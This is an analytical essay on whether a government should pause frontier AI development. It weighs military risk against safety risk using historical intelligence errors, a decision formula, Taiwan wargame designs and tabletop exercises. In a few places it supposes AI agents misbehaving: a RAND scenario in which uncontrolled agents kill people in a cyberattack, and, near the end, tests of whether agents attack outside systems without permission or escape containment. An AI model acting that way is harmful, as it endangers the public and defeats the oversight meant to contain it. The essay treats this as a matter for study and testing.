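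The next estimate, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, dates from August 1960, when the agencies still could not positively identify a single operational site. They nonetheless gave three possible totals for mid-1963: 200, 400 and 700 launchers. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence pointed to an absence of missiles, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, and even the lowest total, which he preferred, was more than twice the actual number.

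Satellite photographs and a spy's reports settled the question. The first usable photographs arrived that same month, and in 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records. They now expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented again and forecast about 250.

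The overestimate had consequences. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once after the Soviet successes of 1957, although the real gap favoured the Americans. Interests also affected the numbers. Parkinson and Potter note that the dissents in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of each armed service.

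In 2002 an overestimate of Iraq's weapons helped to justify a war. The *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), a summary of a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, admits that the agencies had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile, but puts it at probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly as much as 500. After the invasion, inspectors found no such stockpile. The Belfer Center's *Iraq WMD Commission* (2005) reports that a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that nearly everything the agencies had said before the invasion about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was "dead wrong". The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* argues that bad analysis was only part of the problem, and would have been an ordinary foreign policy difficulty without the government's push for war.

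Two overestimates and one underestimate do not give an error rate, because people remember spectacular mistakes and forget the forecasts that were about right. But they do show that a confident estimate of a closed country's capabilities can be much too high or much too low. A government that wants to pause for six months because it believes it has a nine-month lead should therefore consider what would happen if the lead were three months, and one that fears a secret Chinese superintelligence project should ask what evidence there is for it.

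### A rule for deciding without proof

Since neither side can prove its case, a government has to compare risks. Let *p* be the chance that a pause forfeits a great military advantage, and *L* the value of that advantage. Let *q* be the chance that the pause averts a terrible harm, such as losing control of an AI system, and *H* the size of the harm. Finally, *C* stands for the pause's other costs, such as slower medical research. The expected benefit of the pause is *qH* and its expected cost is *pL* + *C*, so pausing is better when

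*qH* > *pL* + *C*

which is the same as *p* < (*qH* − *C*)/*L*.

Suppose *H* is 100, *C* is 0.5 and *q* is 2 per cent. If the military advantage is worth 50, pausing is better only if *p* is below (2 − 0.5)/50, or 3 per cent. If the advantage is worth 10, that threshold rises to 15 per cent. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are invented, but the table shows how much the answer depends on the values chosen.

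| Chance that the pause averts the harm (*q*) | Pausing is better if the advantage is worth 50 and *p* is | Pausing is better if the advantage is worth 10 and *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | never low enough | never low enough |
| 1% | below 1% | below 5% |
| 2% | below 3% | below 15% |
| 5% | below 9% | below 45% |

Both probabilities measure the effect of the pause. If the chance of the harm is 10 per cent without a pause and 8 per cent with one, *q* is 2 per cent, not 10. If a pause would let a reckless rival take the lead and so make the harm more likely, *q* is negative and pausing is never better under this rule. Similarly, *p* is the chance that this pause loses the advantage.

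The rule helps opponents of a pause somewhat. The security argument needs six links to hold, but even if each has only a 56 per cent chance of holding, *p* is about 3 per cent. That is enough to make pausing the worse choice when *L* is 50 and *q* is 2 per cent. Critics of the security argument therefore have to do more than show that dominance is unlikely.

The argument for a pause also depends on a chain of conditions. A pause can avert the harm only if the danger is real, the pause lasts long enough, researchers use the time well and nobody else builds the same system meanwhile. If each of these four conditions has a probability of 38 per cent, *q* is about 2 per cent. A small *q* can still justify a pause if *H* is large, as a small *p* can justify refusing one if *L* is large.

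This is why arguments from small probabilities are tempting but can't settle the dispute by themselves. Suppose an official says that even a tiny chance of Chinese domination is unacceptable, and raises *L* from 50 to 1,000. With *q* at 2 per cent, pausing is then better only if *p* is below 0.15 per cent. A supporter of the pause replies that human extinction would be far worse, and raises *H* from 100 to 10,000. Pausing is now better whenever *p* is below about 20 per cent, though neither of them has offered any new evidence.

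When both losses are that large, *C* hardly matters, and pausing is better if *q*/*p* is greater than *L*/*H*. If the harm is twice as bad as losing the advantage, *q* has to be more than half of *p*. People can use evidence to argue about that comparison, but no available test can distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent chance of something that has never happened. In the table, halving *q* from 2 to 1 per cent lowers the highest *p* at which pausing is still better from 3 to 1 per cent.

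*L* also depends on who is estimating it. An American president will count the whole loss of an American advantage, while a neutral country might see it partly as China's gain. An AI that nobody controls would harm all these countries, so a government that counts only its own losses will be less willing to pause than one that counts everybody's.

The rule suggests a reasonable way to divide the burden of proof. Officials who oppose a pause should provide the evidence for *p* and *L*, since they know what the armed forces can do. Supporters should provide the evidence for *q* and *H*, with help from the companies that have seen the dangers. A short pause that a government can easily lift puts less at risk, so it should require much less evidence than a long unilateral halt.

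Secrecy makes the burden of proof harder to meet, but it does not excuse officials from giving reasons, because they can show classified evidence to members of Congress. Briefing members only on the conclusions may not be enough. In January 1960, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, testified in secret to senators who suspected that the agencies had lowered their missile forecast by changing how they measured the threat. He defended a forecast that the Soviets would have 35 launchers by that summer, but they had four.

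## What evidence would justify a security case against a pause?

Officials who believe a pause could make their country lose a war can test that belief. The best test would be to play out a whole military operation many times, with the current model and with a better one, against an opponent who is free to adapt. The testers would set the objective in advance and count how often each side achieved it. No government has published a test like this.

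The security argument depends on six links between a better model and a lost military advantage, and each needs different evidence.

| Link | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The better model does the task | It succeeds on real military data, including garbled reports and false ones from the enemy | It succeeds on public tests but fails on real data |
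| The task changes an operation | A whole unit does better, from the first report to the last shot | The staff finishes sooner and then waits for fuel, missiles or permission |
| The operation serves the objective | More trials end with the result that officials named beforehand | The unit hits more targets but wins no more often |
| The gain belongs to the better model | Teams with the newer model beat teams with the older one under the same conditions | Teams with the older model and a few more analysts do just as well |
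| The gain lasts | The newer model still helps after the opponent has had months to respond | The opponent cancels the gain within weeks |
| This pause would forfeit it | Past adoption dates show that a delay of this length would have left forces without the model, while the rival had it | Forces would have adopted the model on the same date anyway, or the rival has stopped too |

Officials should name the objective before a trial begins, because a trial that measures many things will usually show an improvement in at least one of them. Suppose Orvia's navy tries a new model and measures 20 unrelated results, from fuel saved to patrol boats sunk. If the model makes no difference, but each result has a 5 per cent chance of looking better by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look better (1 − 0.95^20). If the navy had not named its objective beforehand, it could then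 present that result as the purpose of the trial.

Testing the sixth link requires records more than a trial. The Pentagon knows when each recent model came out and when each unit began using it, so it could work out which of those dates a six-month pause would have changed.

### What decided the Taiwan games

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan is a good example because the defenders' objective is clear and finding ships an hour sooner could matter a great deal. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 wargames of a 2026 invasion, run at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. One team commands the Chinese forces and another the Americans and their partners. Each turn covers three and a half days, and most games cover about three weeks. The players decide what to do, and dice and tables based on past wars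 and weapons data determine what happens. The players had no language model to advise them, so the games show what mattered without one.

In the base scenario, which uses the assumptions Cancian and colleagues thought most likely, China's invasion of Taiwan failed decisively in two of three games and was going badly in the third. Most of the other games used assumptions that favoured China. Many of these ended in stalemate, but none in a clear Chinese victory. China won outright only in two special scenarios, one in which Taiwan fought alone and one in which Japan stayed neutral and American bombers could not take part effectively.

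Four things decided most games, and a better model could affect each of them only in part.

| | What happened in the games | What a better model might add | What it could not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | In the base scenario, the United States fired its whole stock of about 450 LRASMs, its best anti-ship missile, in the first week | Better choice of targets and timing | More missiles in time for the war |
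| Bases | China destroyed most aircraft on the ground, about 90 per cent of the defenders' losses in the base scenario | Faster plans for spreading aircraft out | Concrete shelters, or Japan's permission to use its bases |
| Ships | China lost at least 90 per cent of its landing fleet in the base scenario | Quicker recognition of which ships carry troops | Submarines and bombers to attack them |
| Time | When American forces joined two weeks late, China got more troops ashore | Earlier warning and quicker planning | A president's decision to fight |

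Later studies also emphasise forces and bases. The Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, used a wargame to compare mixes of aircraft, so its conclusions are mostly about aircraft. It concluded in April 2026 that the US Air Force, on its current plans, could not reliably prevent an invasion by 2035, according to 19FortyFive. *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the institute's recommendations include more bombers and fighters, better base defences and a mix of satellites and aircraft for surveillance.

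China might also choose a blockade instead of an invasion. CSIS's *Lights Out?*, published in July 2025, used another 26 war games to study a blockade and found that it could seriously harm Taiwan's energy supply but could also escalate into a large war. A model that helps sink an invasion fleet may do little to keep a power station supplied with gas, so officials should say whether they mean an invasion or a blockade.

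### How much could a model change?

The security case against a pause depends on the size of the military gain, as anti-ship missiles illustrate. Under the base rules of the wargame by Cancian and colleagues, about 5.6 per cent of subsonic anti-ship missiles hit a ship, so 450 of them score about 25 hits. If better planning raised the hit rate by a tenth, the same stock would score two or three more. When Cancian and colleagues set the rate at 25 per cent for both sides, which would mean about 112 hits from that stock, the Chinese fleet sank quickly. A model that improved American missiles that much could decide the war. Officials who expect such a gain should be able to show it in tests at sea.

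The United States also had thousands of JASSM-ERs, a longer-range missile for attacking targets on land. The base scenario assumed that they could hit moving ships, which public evidence had not established. The defenders did worse when the missiles lacked this ability. A better language model might help engineers adapt the missile, but they would still have to fit and test any new parts.

Some of the other improvements don't need AI. Cancian and colleagues estimate that 400 more concrete aircraft shelters would cost $2.4 billion. The United States and Japan could build them during a pause.

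The games may underestimate a new model most in computer attacks. Cancian and colleagues wanted cyber effects to be "significant but not magical", and included only capabilities that a country had demonstrated or had concrete plans to field. In the games, the United States could cut power to some Chinese ports and reduce the troops and supplies China could ship by 20 per cent for one turn. China can land about 16,000 soldiers in the first turn, so this would keep about 3,200 of them off the island if the whole reduction fell on soldiers. Since then, models have become much better at breaking into simulated networks. If a model could keep those ports without power for two weeks, the reduction would last four turns instead of one. But Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours of a 2015 cyberattack, so officials would need evidence that Chinese engineers could not do the same.

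A Chinese lead in AI could also hurt the defenders. In some war games, Taiwan's army could not move reinforcements for the first four days, which let the invaders expand their beachhead. An official could claim that a better Chinese model would cause this kind of delay by breaking into Taiwan's command networks. Testers could check that claim by building a copy of those networks and attacking it, which makes it much more useful than the claim that China would win the AI race.

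### Comparing two models in the same war

Officials might claim that, with a newer model, the defenders would keep Taiwan autonomous in 70 war games out of 100 instead of 50. Cancian and colleagues also judged their games by whether Taiwan stayed autonomous. Counting Chinese battalions ashore would be easier but could mislead, because in the games that favoured China, an average of 43 battalions remained on the island at the end, yet China had not clearly won any of them.

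The base scenario would be a poor test of an American gain because the defenders already do so well in it. To measure one, the organisers would need a harder scenario in which the defenders succeed about half the time with the older model. The base scenario would be better for testing whether a Chinese lead could turn a likely victory into a defeat.

To measure the cost of a pause, the organisers should also vary the model each side has.

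| Situation | Defenders' model | China's model |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | Newer | Older |
| Long American pause | Older | Newer |
| Mutual pause | Older | Older |

The difference in success between the first two rows is the military disadvantage caused by a long unilateral pause. A pause just long enough for China to catch up would leave both sides with equally good models, much like the mutual pause in the last row. The organisers can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but developers could lend them an unreleased one. Extrapolating beyond that model would be risky, as AISI's mistaken prediction about Zero Energy shows.

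In each game, the model would act as a staff adviser, and the players would make the decisions. It would read the same reports as the players, propose targets and routes, forecast the opponent's next move and check orders for mistakes. A model should not also be the umpire, because it might favour plans like its own. Both sides should be free to deceive each other and change tactics. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the American military use AI for deception, so a trial without deception would leave out one of AI's likely uses.

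The organisers would have to change the map, the forces and some of the rules, because CSIS published its games in January 2023. A newer model's training data may include more about those games than an older model's, so the newer model could win by repeating good moves from that data. The organisers should also assign the models to teams at random and not tell the players or the scorers which model each team has. Players learn from each game, so neither model should get all the experienced teams.

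The trial would need many games, because a single result can be very misleading. In one CSIS game, the Chinese player tried to defend the Chinese coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the whole invasion fleet in one turn. Other Chinese strategies did much better. If *p*₁ is the success rate with the older model and *p*₂ the rate with the newer one, the number of games needed with each is roughly

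7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none.

| Success rate with the older and newer model | Games with each model | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 770 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 | 182 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 | 72 |
| 50% and 90% | 17 | 34 |

With 24 games, 12 for each model, the trial could reliably detect only a jump from 50 to about 95 per cent. Detecting the claimed gain of 20 points would take 182 games. CSIS designed its game to be played in a day, so six groups playing five days a week would need about six weeks. Adding a third combination of models would take about three more weeks. That is a lot of officers' time, but very little compared with the harm of a wrong decision about a pause.

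A small difference in the results wouldn't prove the newer model is useless. If the defenders succeeded in 50 per cent of 91 games with the older model and 52 per cent of 91 with the newer one, the true effect could be anything from about 13 points worse to 17 points better. The result would be strong evidence against a gain of 40 points, but not against one of 10.

The same teams could play a series of games to estimate how long a gain lasts. The Chinese team would study earlier games and change its tactics, and after several games it would get the newer model too. If the newer model had raised the defenders' success rate from 50 to 70 per cent, and the rate then fell to 55 per cent before the Chinese team got the model, adaptation alone would have erased three-quarters of the gain.

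A gain in the games matters only if a war occurs while it lasts. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an invasion during a six-month pause, and the pause lowers the defenders' chance of success from 70 to 50 per cent. The chance of losing Taiwan in those months rises from 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. But if Beijing noticed the change and became three times as likely to invade, the chance of losing Taiwan would rise to 1.5 per cent. Weaker deterrence would then add more to the risk than weaker defence, and these games couldn't measure that effect because they start after China has decided to invade. Officials who put such a figure into the rule for weighing a pause should say how much of it depends on a guess about Beijing.

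### What each kind of test can show

A wargame can show how people's decisions interact, such as whether a player who loses aircraft will also lose track of enemy submarines. It can't show whether a weapon works, because the designers write that into the rules. If they decide that a newer model can shut down twice as many ports, the defenders may win more often, but that result only shows what follows from the assumption. A wargame can directly test the advice a model gives players, but the model's effect on hacking or missile accuracy has to be measured in other tests. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick ran a Taiwan exercise once for a congressional committee, and they told Congress that such exercises are not meant to predict a war and that a single run gives only preliminary insights.

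*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) compared how a group of people and OpenAI's GPT-4 managed the same simulated crisis, in which an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese ships block attempts to help it. The people tended to escalate, while GPT-4 played defensively, according to NSI, the George Mason University institute that published the study. The study tested only one model, which is now very old. Comparing two models of different ages would have given more evidence about what a country would lose by pausing.

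Testers can measure how well models hack directly on cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which AISI tests models. They can give an older and a newer model the same network, repeat the attack, and add defenders who also use a model. But they can't be sure an enemy's real network resembles the simulated one, and a successful attack on the range doesn't show that a real attack would stop ships from sailing.

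A field exercise can test the models' plans with real troops, radios and bad weather. Half the units could plan with the older model and half with the newer one, and the organisers could measure how many supplies arrived or how many mock targets the units found. The opposing side must be free to hide, move and jam radios. The exercise would still differ from war because the troops wouldn't fear dying and it would end on a fixed date.

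Only real operations involve a real enemy, but they rarely allow a fair comparison. Commanders give the best tools to the most important missions, and nobody can rerun the Iran campaign with an older version of Claude. Brookings (2022) also points out that no two advanced militaries have ever fought each other with their full range of modern conventional, space and cyber weapons. The Pentagon could still run a fair comparison in routine work. It could draw lots to decide which supply depots get a new model three months early, then compare them with the others during those months. This would be cheap and would show how much one generation of models adds to supply work, which matters in every war.

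### RAND's exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises test how officials decide in an AI crisis. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of them. In a typical session, 10 to 16 participants spend two hours acting as the president's senior security advisers. The scenario specifies what the AI can do, so the participants' decisions can't show whether a real model could do it. RAND's Girven writes that the goal is preparedness, not prediction.

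*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. Participants who suspected China wanted a forceful response, including steps to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If the attacker was an AI that nobody controlled, participants wanted to work with China to stop it from spreading. They thought it would be very hard to do both. In the second turn, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

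In another report in the series, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of a scenario that is closer to the debate about a pause. China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants wanted a way to check such claims and to find out quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who expected one favoured a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China. The participants could not settle the question, so their recommendations depended heavily on what they already believed.

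Researchers have since used the method for other subjects and in other countries. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran three with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which they describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. RAND could also use the method to test whether better evidence changes what groups recommend, by giving half of them a vague warning that China is ahead and the other half the results of a trial comparing two models.

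### Checking secret evidence

The military would want to keep some of these results secret. The Washington Times (2023) reports that the military keeps the results of its wargames against China secret to avoid revealing weaknesses, although people involved have said that China often wins. Cancian and colleagues suggest that those games differ from theirs because some cover only the first few days, when the defenders are weakest, while others deliberately test a plan under bad conditions or leave the results to an umpire's judgement.

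Secret data can also be wrong, partly because few people are allowed to challenge it. Cancian and colleagues give the example of the AIM-9J, an American air-to-air missile. Classified tests before its use in Vietnam predicted a hit rate of 92 per cent, but the actual rate was 13 per cent.

Congress could have its auditors check a secret claim about AI. After the 1991 Gulf War, its auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, used classified data to evaluate the air campaign and later published an unclassified version of the evaluation. Cancian and colleagues cite its finding that 282 of 307 attempted Tomahawk launches achieved flight. For a trial of two models, members of Congress could receive the objective, the scoring rules and the planned number of games before the first game, so that officials could not change the measure of success after seeing the results.

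Outside experts with security clearances could also examine the data, but much depends on who chooses them. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders, known as Team B, review its secret evidence on Soviet forces. Its members already thought the CIA was too optimistic, and several of their conclusions proved exaggerated. Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean the system was already in secret use. A panel on AI should include people who favour a pause and people who oppose one, and they should agree beforehand on what would count against the claim.

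An allied institute such as AISI could repeat the trial with its own players and scorers. It already tests American models and has less reason than the Pentagon to defend the Pentagon's programmes. Officials could then publish the difference between the two models' results without saying how either model finds ships or enters networks. An enemy could learn something even from that, so in some cases officials might publish only whether the result passed the threshold reviewers had set.

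Reviewers also need to know that American intelligence agencies state probability and confidence separately. In their standard vocabulary, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. Confidence, which can be low, moderate or high, describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An agency could judge with low confidence that China is very likely to have an equally good model within six months. A politician who repeats only "very likely" leaves out the warning that the evidence is thin. High confidence can also be misplaced, as it was in the agencies' 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes.

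### What should change the mind of someone who favours a pause?

Supporters of a pause should also say in advance what would change their minds. Suppose two independent groups ran the Taiwan trial and both found that a long American pause lowered the defenders' success rate from 70 to 40 per cent. Suppose also that Chinese forces were adopting new models as fast as American ones. Supporters should then give up on a long unilateral pause or explain why the danger it averts outweighs the drop in the defenders' success rate. The same result would count against a verified mutual pause only if the defenders did just as badly in games where both sides had equally capable models.

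Evidence about safety matters as much as evidence about military power. A supporter of a six-month pause could list the problems that researchers should solve during it, such as reliably keeping agents inside a test network. If the researchers had made no progress after six months, the case for another six would be weaker. It would be weaker still if they reported that they needed a more capable model to continue. Supporters should also change their minds if chips and researchers moved to less careful developers abroad.

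The danger might turn out to be smaller than feared. If independent testers tried 3,000 times, under realistic conditions, to get a new model's agents to attack an outside system without permission, and never succeeded, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate in such tests was below about 1 in 1,000. That would be reassuring for a model that runs a few hundred times, but a company that runs a million agents a day could still see up to 1,000 attacks daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a billion would take about three billion clean trials. Evidence that safeguards can stop an attack after it starts would therefore also be important, and testers can gather it by deliberately starting attacks and counting how many get out.
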